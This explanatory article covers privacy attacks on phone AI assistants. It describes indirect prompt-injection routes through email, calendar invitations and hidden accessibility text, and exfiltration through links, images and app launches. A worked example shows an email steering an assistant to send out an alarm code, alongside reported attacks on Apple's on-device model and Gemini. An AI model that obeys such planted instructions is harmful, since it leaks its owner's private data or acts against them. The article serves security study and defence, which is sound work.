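# Prompt injection, model inversion and training-data inference attacks on phone AI assistants

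## How an on-device assistant works and where it holds personal data

A phone assistant is software that answers questions and carries out tasks on a smartphone, using data the phone holds about its owner. Current assistants run on language models, programs that take in text (often images and sound too) and generate a continuation of it, one fragment at a time. The output depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts a very large collection of example text well. An on-device model runs on the phone itself, but many assistants also send some requests to bigger models in data centres, so the label "on-device assistant" is often only partly accurate.

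Phone AI assistants read messages, mail, calendars, photos and on-screen content, and security researchers have studied three kinds of attack that could extract this information. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the assistant reads for the user, such as an email. Model inversion reconstructs private data from a model's outputs, its internal states or the numerical representations it derives from text. Training-data inference means learning about a model's training data, either by deciding whether it included a particular record (membership inference) or by getting the model to reproduce text it memorised (training-data extraction). How exposed a piece of information is depends largely on where it sits in the system, which is easiest to see by following one request.

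### One request from question to answer

Suppose an iPhone owner asks Siri, "When does my sister's flight land?" The question contains neither the sister's name nor a flight number, so the assistant first has to find them. Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant, was released publicly with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, as Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported. A software layer that Apple calls the system orchestrator manages the search. It coordinates data from a search index, the screen and tools that act inside apps, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

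The index is the one behind Spotlight, the iPhone's search function. Apple describes it as semantic, meaning that it matches by meaning rather than by exact words, so a text reading "touching down around six" can turn up for a question about landing. Engineers usually build such an index from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of each message or photo. Items with similar meanings get similar lists. A search turns the question into a list as well and returns the items whose lists are closest to it. Apple lets app developers add their own content to the index. In July 2026, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported the first examples of Siri AI reading other companies' apps. In a test version of iOS 27, it read battery levels from electric-car apps.

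For the flight question, the search might return a text from the sister with her flight number and a calendar entry about picking her up from the airport. The assistant then assembles the context, which is all the text and images that the model receives for one request. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, divides the context into the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, and extra material such as calendar events. Unless the model has been trained on the owner's data, anything personal in the answer must come from the context.

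The sister's text gives a scheduled arrival, but the plane may be late, so the model's first output is probably a tool call to look up the flight number on the web. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for other software to do something. A component called the executor runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the model outputs an answer for the user.

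The assistant also has tools with more serious effects than lookups. When a developer describes an app's action in one of Apple's standard formats, Siri's model can select that action as a tool. The example in Apple's talk is deleting a photo.

Even in this harmless exchange, the model received the sister's text in the same stream as the owner's question. The tool call also sent the flight number off the phone, and would have done so even if the model had run locally.

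### Which requests leave the phone

When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, it said that the Spotlight index and the toolbox work entirely on the device. The model often runs elsewhere, and the device then sends it whatever the search retrieved from the index.

Apple built its third generation of five models with Google. Two of them run on the phone. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time; the phone keeps the full set in flash storage and loads the portion it needs into working memory. Apple restricts it to recent high-end devices such as the iPhone 17 Pro. The other three models run on servers. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. Apple reserves it for its most demanding uses, including agentic tool use, meaning chains of tool calls much like the flight lookup. So the errands Apple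 advertises for Siri AI are also the requests most likely to leave the phone.

Apple's name for its server system is Private Cloud Compute. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) gives the reason for it: the context is deeply private data from all of a person's apps, and Apple cannot ship that to just any company for processing. In Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company restates five requirements:

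- Servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards.
- Technical means, and not just policy, enforce the guarantees.
- No member of staff has privileged access to a running server.
- An attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system.
- Outsiders can verify all this.

Apple extended the system to Google Cloud in June 2026 and said at the time that the Google servers would gradually get the full set of protections over the summer.

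In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and confirmed that a research iPhone with iOS 26.2 used the same implementation. They found that the device uses Apple's published protocol. It encrypts the request and sends it through another company's relay, which sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the contents. The server reads the contents but does not see the address. The phone proves that it is entitled to the service with digital tokens, which Apple designed so that nobody can link them to an account.

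Dittmar and colleagues also confirmed that replies did not depend on a user's earlier requests. This is what one would expect if the servers store nothing, but it is limited evidence, because a server could log every request without feeding the log to the model. The researchers concede that cryptography alone cannot force a server to delete data. The server's software has to do that, and the reassurance that it does comes from Apple publishing the software images, which outside researchers can run and inspect.

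Some token checks were looser than Apple's documentation described. Tokens meant for a single use worked several times, and the servers did not check that two related tokens belonged together. Neither gap exposed anyone's messages. A third finding affects privacy more directly. One value in the tokens could link separate requests, although only the server that processes a request receives all the information needed to do so. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

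In Dittmar and colleagues' tests on macOS 15.4, proofreading and changes of tone ran on the device, while summaries, lists of key points, custom writing instructions and suggested email replies went to the cloud. A background process chose the route without notifying the user, and no setting kept everything local. Automatic email previews also ran on the device, so the paper's claim that all of a user's emails go to Apple's servers once the AI features are on seems too strong.

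All of these tests predate Siri AI and the Google Cloud servers, and the routing has changed since. Image generation ran locally in the tests, but Apple's privacy page of 14 September 2026 gives it as an example of a cloud task. Ranking notifications by priority stays on the phone, according to the same page. Owners can turn on a log and export a report of the requests that went to Private Cloud Compute, but this helps only after the requests have been sent. Apple now asks before some features use Google's servers. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* describes the permission prompt in both iOS 26 and the iOS 27 test version.

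Siri can also send requests off the phone by searching the web for current information or by passing a question, or a whole document, to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Siri asks for confirmation before using ChatGPT, but the owner can turn this off, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Apple may collect the approximate size of a cloud request, the feature involved and the time it took, but not its content.

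Gemini Nano is Google's on-device model for Android, and AICore is the system service that runs it for apps. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, explain that AICore has no direct internet access, handles each app's requests separately, and keeps no record of inputs or outputs. In their example, a keyboard app can suggest replies without direct access to the conversation, because the code that reads the conversation runs in a sealed part of the system. By this account, a request to Gemini Nano stays on the phone. However, the account comes from Google and covers a component that apps call, not a complete assistant. Once an app has the model's answer, nothing in AICore prevents the app from uploading it.

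### Five places where personal data can sit

The sister's text message started in the Messages app, but by the time Siri has answered, traces of it may exist in several other forms, each open to different attacks.

- The context contains the text itself, word for word, for as long as the request lasts, on the phone or in a server's memory. Prompt injection acts here. Because tool calls can bring more material into the context, an injected instruction may reach well beyond what was there at the start.
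- The search index holds an embedding of the message, and unlike the context it persists. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, argue that embeddings, summaries and inferred facts deserve treatment as private data in their own right, not as technical metadata. Model inversion is the attack that tries to turn the numbers back into words.
- Saved memory and caches keep material from past conversations. The Siri app syncs its conversation history across the owner's devices through iCloud. Models also keep a cache of intermediate numbers so that they need not process earlier text again at each turn. For longer exchanges, Private Cloud Compute holds such a cache in encrypted form and, as Chung and Badhe note, cannot read it between turns without keys from the phone. Model inversion applies to the cached numbers. Saved conversations are ordinary text, so prompt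 injection can draw on them if the assistant loads them into a context.
- Weights trained on users' data are a less obvious store. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and some of that data can stay recoverable from the weights afterwards. Training-data inference is the attack to consider here. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026 and so older than Siri AI, mentions speech-recognition models personalised to the owner. It also allows Apple to keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years, under an identifier not tied to the owner's account, and to fine-tune models such as Siri's and Translate's on them.
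- The vendor's original weights are the same for every customer. Apple trained its current models on public, licensed, purchased, open-source and synthetic data, plus data from dedicated studies, and says that it used neither its users' private data nor their interactions. That statement concerns the foundation models, so it does not contradict the older policy on Siri transcripts. Training-data inference against these weights could still bring up personal details about people who appear in public text, whether or not they own an iPhone.

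Prompt injection can expose the sister's message while it is in the context, and inversion can expose it for as long as its embedding exists. Training-data inference can expose it only if someone has trained a model on it.

### Who could reach the data

Whether an attack is practical depends on what the attacker can already access. Chung and Badhe, both at Google, sort attackers into seven classes by access. The phone examples in the table are illustrations.

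| Class | Who has the access | Example on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Author of content that the assistant reads | A stranger sends the owner a calendar invitation |
| A1 | App with ordinary permissions | A note-taking app calls the on-device model |
| A2 | Outside service that receives a tool call | A flight-tracking site receives the flight number |
| A3 | Another person who uses the device | A partner who knows the passcode scrolls through old Siri conversations |
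| A4 | Administrator, repairer or forensic examiner | An employer manages a work phone, or a police laboratory copies a backup |
| A5 | Operator of a cloud or diagnostic service | A company runs the servers that take requests too heavy for the phone |
| A6 | Malware without full control of the system | A malicious app reads the files that its permissions allow |

The scheme separates attackers into classes because a result for one class does not carry over to a stronger one. A system that withstands hostile emails (A0) may still expose all its data to malware (A6). Of the three attacks, indirect prompt injection needs only A0 access, which anyone with the owner's email address has. To invert the embeddings in a phone's index, an attacker must first obtain them, which usually takes something like A4 or A6 access. Training-data inference needs either a copy of the weights or the ability to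 query the model, which an app in class A1 may have. Chung and Badhe leave out attackers with complete control of the operating system and vendors that deliberately steal their customers' data, since no assistant could keep a secret from either.

Chung and Badhe then audited four systems: Apple's on-device models as app developers could use them in 2025, Private Cloud Compute, Android's AICore with Gemini Nano, and Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that saves and indexes snapshots of the screen. They scored each system on five dimensions. A 0 requires positive evidence that a safeguard is missing. A 1 means a broad policy or setting, a 2 means a safeguard designed for that feature, and a 3 means one that the vendor enforces and has tested. They recorded "undetermined" when the documents did not provide enough evidence for a score.

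| System | Access to data | Separation of contexts | Memory and retention | Tools and cloud routing | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device models (2025) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

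The first two columns show that, for each of the four systems, the vendor documents who may receive a request, or which app or account it belongs to, but no limit on which data a given task may use. Private Cloud Compute's safeguards begin once the phone has put the request together, so they cannot show that the phone selected no more than the task needed. If Siri attached forty of the sister's messages when one would do, the servers would protect all forty equally well. The undetermined column concerns the step at which the flight number left the phone. Chung and Badhe could not establish from the documents exactly when and how users of any of the four systems learn of such a transfer.

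The scores are weak evidence of how well any of these systems would withstand an attack, because Chung and Badhe worked from public documents and did not attack the systems. They designed tests for unauthorised retrieval, leakage between contexts and incomplete deletion, but did not run them. A vendor with good unpublished safeguards would score badly, and a score of 3 was practically impossible because it requires test evidence that was not in the public record. One author and a colleague, both at Google, rated the systems separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items, but this was a weak check on the scoring because 12 of the 20 were in columns where every system got the same rating.

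Part of Private Cloud Compute's accountability score is based on an outside review by the audit firm Ernst & Young, which examined the controls on how Apple provisions the servers. The report, published by Apple (2026), covers the year to April 2026 but does not cover how the AI service behaves. Chung and Badhe also warn against adding up component scores to judge a product, and they left complete assistants out of their own audit, so Siri AI as a whole has no score.

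## How prompt injection reaches a phone assistant and gets data out

In the flight example, nothing forced the model to treat the owner's question as a request and the sister's text message only as information, and indirect prompt injection exploits this.

### Why a model can treat content as a command

A language model processes its context as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. He compared this to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input. Passing the command and the data separately reliably prevents SQL injection. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April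 2023 he added that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to much the same view in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the usual defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated.

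Software helps a model tell the parts of its context apart by wrapping each part in role tags, which mark it as the developer's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or the output of a tool. Developers train the model to follow the user and to treat tool output, such as a web page or an email, as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags affect the model's internal processing.

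The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five tags and recorded the numbers that the model computed for each token. They used these numbers to train a role probe, a simple classifier that estimates which tag a token carries. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the numbers. The researchers then applied such probes to 200 real conversations in four open models of 20 to 120 billion weights. The style of the text affected the probes' estimates more than the tag did. When user-written text was relabelled as tool output, it still registered as 76–88% "user" and never as more than 20% "tool".

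To connect this with attacks, Ye and colleagues asked an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group rated most like it.

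That result is a correlation, but another of their experiments comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers added text in the style of the model's reasoning to harmful chat requests, and 61% of the attempts succeeded. When they rewrote the added text to keep its argument but not its style, the success rate fell to 10%. The same imitation worked on agents. Ordinary injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, while commands accompanied by imitated reasoning succeeded in 56–70%. Resistance to familiar attacks is therefore a poor guide to resistance to new ones, though none of these models ran on a phone.

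Ye and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the boundary between roles does not exist in a model's internal representations. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models with 7 and 8 billion weights, which are closer to phone size. They presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A probe of the models' internal representations could tell the two apart even when the quotation marks were misleading. It scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

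However, in these prompts the user stated openly what to do with the text, and no attacker was imitating anyone. The two wordings also asked for different tasks, so the probe may partly have detected the task. More importantly, a model can carry the relevant information without that information controlling what it does next. Yu and colleagues altered the model's internal state along the direction that separated instructions from data. In the 7-billion-weight model's middle layers, where a probe could already read the distinction, the change never altered which tool the model chose. In later layers it flipped 82–98% of choices.

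*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) offers partial support for role confusion from two newer open models. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, adapted the role probes to measure how much injected text resembled developer instructions. The probes separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than they separated failed ones, though on one model the gap was small (0.80 against 0.76). A measure of how far the model's attention shifted away from the user's request did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 and 0.89. Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote that the content looked risky but took no defensive action in 47% of the turns where a probe had flagged an injection. Role confusion is therefore a well-supported cause of successful prompt injection, but other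 causes also contribute.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the model's interface. Willison coined the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 abandoning a translation task because of instructions in the text to be translated. McHugh (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that his company, Preamble, found the weakness first, called it "command injection" and, by its own account, reported it to OpenAI in May 2022.

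Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's cloud-based chatbot and on test applications built on GPT-4. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the attack as involving a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that influences the agent without authority to direct it.

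Indirect prompt injection matters much more for a phone owner's privacy than direct injection. An owner who types a malicious instruction into Siri is attacking their own assistant, and a stranger can type one only with the phone in hand. Greshake and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which a website secretly adds an instruction to text that the user copies and pastes into a chatbot.

### Ways into the phone

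Almost everything an assistant reads can carry an injection, but some routes require more of the attacker than others. The last column of the table below uses Chung and Badhe's access classes.

| Route | How the attacker's text gets there | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Email or text message | A stranger sends it | A0 |
| Notification | The preview repeats part of an incoming message | A0 |
| Calendar invitation | It sits in the event's title or description | A0 |
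| Web page | It appears on the page, or only in the page's code | A0 |
| Shared file, note or contact card | The owner opens or saves something from the attacker | A0 |
| Text drawn over another app, or hidden in an app's screen | A malicious app displays it or exposes it to the assistant | A1 |
| The agent's own stored guidance | Someone alters the file | Usually A6 |

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) is the source for most of these routes. It describes nine attacks on two frameworks for agents that operate Android phones. The frameworks rely mainly on Android's accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that screen readers for blind users also use. An app can put text in the tree that never appears on the display, so the agent can receive instructions that the phone's owner cannot see. In eight of the nine attacks, the planted text directed the agent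 to leave its task, open the phone's settings and report the build number, a harmless stand-in for private data. The agents used models with 31 and 35 billion weights, more than either of Apple's on-device models. Siri is a different system, so these experiments suggest routes to check but don't show that Siri is vulnerable to them.

For an injection to work, the attacker's text must reach the phone and the assistant must load it into its context. A request to summarise recent notifications loads whatever has arrived. A search is more selective. If Siri's index returns only items close in meaning to the question, an attacker's email about parcels will probably not turn up when the owner asks about a flight.

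In 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a cloud assistant for office work. According to McHugh, the attack used a long email that repeated its instructions under many different topic headings, so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wider range of questions. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Scientific American reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

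### Ways out

The simplest way for an attacker to get data out is to have the assistant send it in a message. Greshake and colleagues foresaw assistants that would follow instructions in an email, look up personal data and email it to the attacker. They also pointed out that such an assistant could forward the instructions and so infect other people's assistants.

A link works just as well, because a web address can include data and the server records every address requested from it. The assistant may open the link itself, or the owner may tap it. EchoLeak's link pointed to an image that the software loaded automatically, so neither the assistant nor the owner had to open it. Copilot's page allowed connections only to approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched other pages on request and passed the data on.

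By calling other apps, an assistant can expose information that was never in its context. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a demonstration from *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) in which a calendar invitation led Google's cloud-based Gemini assistant to open a Zoom link, after which the attacker could receive video of the victim. The 2025 paper notes that launching apps this way worked only on Android.

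A changed record leaks data only if the attacker can read it, such as a shared calendar or a public post. NowSecure's *iOS 27 Security* (2026) reports an example from Apple in which instructions in a calendar led an app's agent to post private data publicly, make a payment or delete the user's content. Deleting content does damage without revealing anything. Google similarly warns developers in *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* (Android Developers), using the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's tasks.

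The last way to get data out is to deceive the owner. An injected instruction can make even an assistant with no tools ask for a password or recommend a fraudulent site, and the owner may trust its answer more than the same words in a stranger's email. The software that displays an answer can also leak data without involving the owner. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet attack in which a model produced only text, but the text included control codes. Apple's Terminal program on the Mac interpreted the codes and sent customer data out in a network request.

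### Three conditions, and whether a local model removes any

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily trick an assistant into handing over private data when three conditions hold: the assistant has access to the data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. He listed attacks on more than a dozen products, including the iPhone app for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and observed that vendors had usually responded by blocking the channel used to send the data out.

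Willison had applied the same reasoning to Siri three months earlier in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*. He called an assistant that reads apps and acts in them "the worst possible combination" for prompt injection, and guessed that this risk was behind Apple's delay. Apple has not confirmed this, though it has since adopted his framework. Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* quotes an Apple security engineer citing Willison's three conditions by name at the company's 2026 developer conference.

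Running the model on the phone doesn't remove the first condition, access to private data, and may increase that access, because the messages, photos and search index are already there. It also doesn't keep out untrusted content, since a stranger's email arrives over the network wherever the model runs.

An on-device model can meet the third condition without an internet connection of its own if the assistant carries out its tool calls. Private data could leave the phone in a web lookup, just as the flight number did. Local processing does keep the context away from whoever operates the cloud servers, but that protects against a different attacker.

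A narrower set of tools would remove the third condition, a way to send data out. An on-device model that only summarises an email on the screen, with no links or images in its output, cannot send anything out by itself. Adding web search to the same model would restore that ability. AppleInsider's *On-device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* likewise concludes, from an attack on Apple's local model, that local models are not automatically more secure.

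### One email and three permissions

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise an email that an attacker has written to look like a courier's delivery notice. Besides the delivery details, the email contains instructions for the assistant to search the owner's messages for an alarm code, which the owner once texted to their sister, and to open a web address with the code in it. The assistant can read email, search messages and open links, and it follows the instructions. Opening the address sends the code to the attacker, and the owner still gets an accurate summary.

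Without permission to search messages, the assistant can still open the address, but it has nothing valuable to put in it because the context contains only the owner's request and the attacker's own email. The attacker learns that someone processed the email and when, which is roughly what tracking images in marketing emails reveal. But if the owner had asked for a summary of the whole inbox, the context would include other people's emails, and the attacker would not need the message search.

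If the assistant lacks permission to open links, cannot send messages, and runs in an app that does not load images in its answers, it may still find the alarm code, but the code stays in its context. The attacker must then persuade the owner to help, perhaps by getting the assistant to include in its summary a request for a reply containing the code.

If the owner removes the assistant's access to email, this email becomes harmless, but the attacker can send a text message instead. A message search returns texts from strangers as well as from the sister, so this single permission gives the assistant both private data and untrusted content. Switching off one app therefore does not always remove one of Willison's three conditions.

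McHugh's model divides an attack like this into seven components.

| Component | Function | In the courier email |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vector | Brings the text to the model | Indirect, by email |
| Carrier | Makes the surrounding content look ordinary | The delivery notice |
| Concealment | Hides the instruction from people or filters | Optional, such as text the mail app does not display |
| Context-break | Makes what follows look like a new instruction | Optional, such as a passage implying that the summary is finished |
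| Privilege escalation | Overcomes refusals or misuses existing access | Misuse of the message search and link tools |
| Payload | States the attacker's goals | Find the code, then send it |
| Return channel | Carries the result to the attacker | The web request |

Removing email access blocks the delivery vector, removing message search takes away half of the payload, and removing links closes the return channel. According to McHugh, an indirect attack on an agent usually needs those three components and the carrier. As the privilege escalation entry shows, training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection here, because the owner wants the assistant to search messages and open links. McHugh gives EchoLeak the same privilege escalation label because Copilot used only access it already had. McHugh's model is a vocabulary for describing attacks, and McHugh did not test whether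 different analysts would assign the same labels.

### When the same words are an attack

McHugh's components mostly describe what the attacker builds. Chang and colleagues add the user's task and the system, because the same sentence can be an attack or a proper request depending on the setting. For example, if a document contains an instruction to send a report to a certain address, an assistant asked to summarise the document should only mention the instruction, while an assistant asked to carry out the document's instructions should send the report.

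Their taxonomy has nine dimensions with two categories each:

- whether the system trusts the source
- whether the attack arrives in one piece or several
- whether the user can see it
- whether a person could understand it without decoding
- whether it waits for a condition
- whether it changes what the assistant stores for later
- whether it concerns the subject of the user's task
- whether it changes which actions the assistant takes, or only their content
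- whether it lets the original task finish

The courier email arrives in one piece from an untrusted source, strays from the subject of the task, adds actions and lets the assistant finish its summary. Other attacks look different. Chang and colleagues describe one in which a document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft's Copilot to give a normal summary and ask whether it had helped. When the user answered either yes or no, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory, where it affected later conversations. Removing the document afterwards would not have removed the instruction.

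Tests cover this variety unevenly. Chang and colleagues found that 19 of the 144 possible category pairings had no examples in nine sets of test attacks. The missing pairings included 15 of the 36 made up only of the less common categories.

The researchers also checked whether such gaps can hide weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, a cloud model, had resisted every attack in a set of 40 existing test attacks. They had another model rewrite these attacks so that each one depended on a condition, stayed on the subject of the user's task and changed only the content of an action or answer. Seven then succeeded. The sample is small, and the researchers had chosen Luna partly for its perfect score on the originals, so its score could only fall. Still, the original score had overstated the model's safety.

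Willison's three conditions concern data theft, so they also don't cover attacks that change only the content of an answer. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, an invoice contains an instruction to report a total of $50 instead of $500. An assistant that can only summarise that invoice could still give its owner the wrong figure.

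## Prompt injection shown on Apple's and Google's assistants

The best-documented attack on the iPhone's own model also produced only a wrong answer. In April 2026 RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, reported that it could make Apple's on-device model output text of an attacker's choosing. Two attacks on Google's Gemini did get personal data off a phone, but Gemini's model runs in Google's data centres.

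### Forced output from Apple's on-device model

Apple lets apps send text to the small language model built into iOS and macOS. According to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, apps apparently cannot access the model's weights, and every request passes through the operating system. Apple has published few details of how the operating system handles these requests, but RSAC's researchers believe that one filter checks the input and another checks the output. If either filter detects something unsafe, the request fails and the app gets no answer.

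The researchers imagined an attacker who controls part of the emails, web pages or PDFs that an app processes with the model. In Chung and Badhe's scheme this is A0 access, the weakest class. The attacker wants the model to produce something that the filters would normally block, such as abuse or a phishing message. The attacker's text has to override the task that the app's developer gave the model and get past both filters.

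RSAC used Neural Exec, a technique that Dario Pasquini and two colleagues published in 2024, to override the task. Attackers usually write injected instructions by hand, but Neural Exec uses a computer search to find text that makes a model carry out whatever instruction accompanies it. The text looks like gibberish to a person. An attacker can reuse it with a new instruction without repeating the search, and it still works in the middle of ordinary text. RSAC also disguised the forbidden words so that neither filter recognised them, although a person would read them normally on screen.

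The researchers prepared three pools of text for the test. The first contained tasks that a developer might set, such as changing a passage to American spelling. The second contained offensive or harmful sentences for the model to output, and the third contained harmless Wikipedia paragraphs. Each trial combined one random item from each pool, and the attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials.

The random pairing kept the researchers from choosing combinations that happened to work. With only 100 trials, sampling error alone means the true rate on this mix of texts could be anywhere from roughly 67% to 83%. RSAC also wrote the harmful sentences itself, so the rate in real apps could fall outside that range.

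A trial counted as a success if the model produced the chosen sentence. The prompts consisted of a task, a Wikipedia paragraph and the attacker's text, so they contained no private data. The claim about personal data comes from RSAC's companion article for general readers, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, which suggests that an attacker might have been able to reach health data in the SmartGym fitness app or family videos edited with the VLLO app.

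That is a projection, because data could leave either app only if the app met all three of Willison's conditions, and RSAC did not show that either app does. RSAC's technical post makes a narrower claim, that the possible harm is limited to the data and functions a developer has opened to the model.

The 76% is the chance that the model repeated a sentence. AppleInsider mentioned the high success rate and the potential access to sensitive data together, so a reader could mistake the figure for the chance of losing data.

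### How many people the flaw exposed

RSAC estimated that 100,000 to more than 1 million people were using apps open to the attack. To estimate downloads, the researchers counted App Store reviews for apps that Apple had highlighted, as of September 2025, for using the on-device model, and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review. They then estimated what share of those downloads was recent enough to include the AI features.

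On this assumption, an app with 1,000 reviews would have between 20,000 and 200,000 customers, before the reduction for older downloads. The range is this wide because the highest assumed review rate is ten times the lowest, so the estimate is mostly a guess about how often people write reviews.

It also counts everyone with an app that calls the model, even if the app never gives the model text from a stranger, so it is probably higher than the number of people an attacker could have reached. But it leaves out apps that Apple did not highlight. Even 1 million users would be only 0.5% of the 200 million devices that RSAC estimated could run Apple's AI features in December 2025. Exposure was limited mainly because few apps used the model, and that protection shrinks as more developers adopt it.

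RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. According to RSAC, Apple hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. Apple reviewed the technical post before publication, which makes this account somewhat more credible, but AppleInsider noted in April that the company had not publicly detailed the changes. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) doesn't mention the on-device model or credit RSAC. The only Siri flaw it lists involved someone with physical access to a locked phone.

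RSAC's posts include no results from repeating the 100 trials on the updated software, so it is unclear whether Apple made the model harder to hijack in general or only changed its filters to detect this disguise. A filter change alone might not stop an attacker who wants a misleading summary with no forbidden words in it, because that attack might not need the disguise.

### Calendar invitations and emails sent to Gemini

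For *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked three versions of Google's assistant in early 2025: the Gemini web app, the Gemini phone app, and Google Assistant running on Gemini. The assistants had access to real tools, and the researchers used only their own accounts.

In these products, a main model called the orchestrator plans the work and hands parts of it to agents for the calendar, email, home devices and other apps. Google had already tried to contain injections by letting only the orchestrator start agents and by keeping each agent's context private. But the calendar agent has to send the orchestrator the events it finds, including their titles. An instruction in the title of an invitation therefore reached the orchestrator, which could use all the other agents.

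The researchers describe 14 attacks and sort them into five classes.

| Class | What happens | Attacks | Personal data exposed in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The injected text changes the current conversation | Abusive speech, spam, phishing | None |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The assistant saves the text for later conversations | Disinformation | None |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text also acts on it | Deleting or adding calendar events | None |
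| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent acts | Opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching lights | None |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens another app on the phone | File download, finding the user's location, Zoom video, theft of meeting details, theft of emails, a self-spreading worm | Approximate location, live video, six meeting titles, the subject of an email |

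The researchers argued that three of the 14 attacks were possible but did not test them. They based the phishing attack on the spam test, in which Gemini recommended an investment and supplied a link. For disinformation, they relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They extrapolated the worm, which would send itself to the victim's contacts, from the email theft.

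Only the last class exposed personal data, and it worked only on Android. The amounts of data were small. The researchers scored one attack as a "theft of emails", but it sent out only the subject line of an email. The location came from the phone's internet address, which typically identifies a town or neighbourhood. The video is the most serious result because it showed the person holding the phone, not just a record about them.

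The attacker needed only the victim's email address. A Google setting determines whether the calendar shows invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the owner has responded. Nassi, Cohen and Yair thought most people probably keep the default, but did not measure this. They also pointed out that a spouse, a boss or a former friend would often count as a known sender.

The owner then had to ask Gemini about upcoming events or recent emails and, for most of the attacks, reply to its answer. Google had stopped injected text from starting an unrelated agent immediately, so the researchers used a technique Rehberger had published to delay the action until the owner's next message. The owner never had to tap a link or install anything. The researchers describe this as halfway between an attack that needs one click and one that needs none, which seems fair for people who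 talk to their assistant every day.

### Where the 73% comes from

The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk. Their method, adapted from the car security standard ISO/SAE 21434, combines scores for likelihood and impact.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is best for the attacker. A typical Gemini attack needs only a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no special moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine action by the user (2):

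(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

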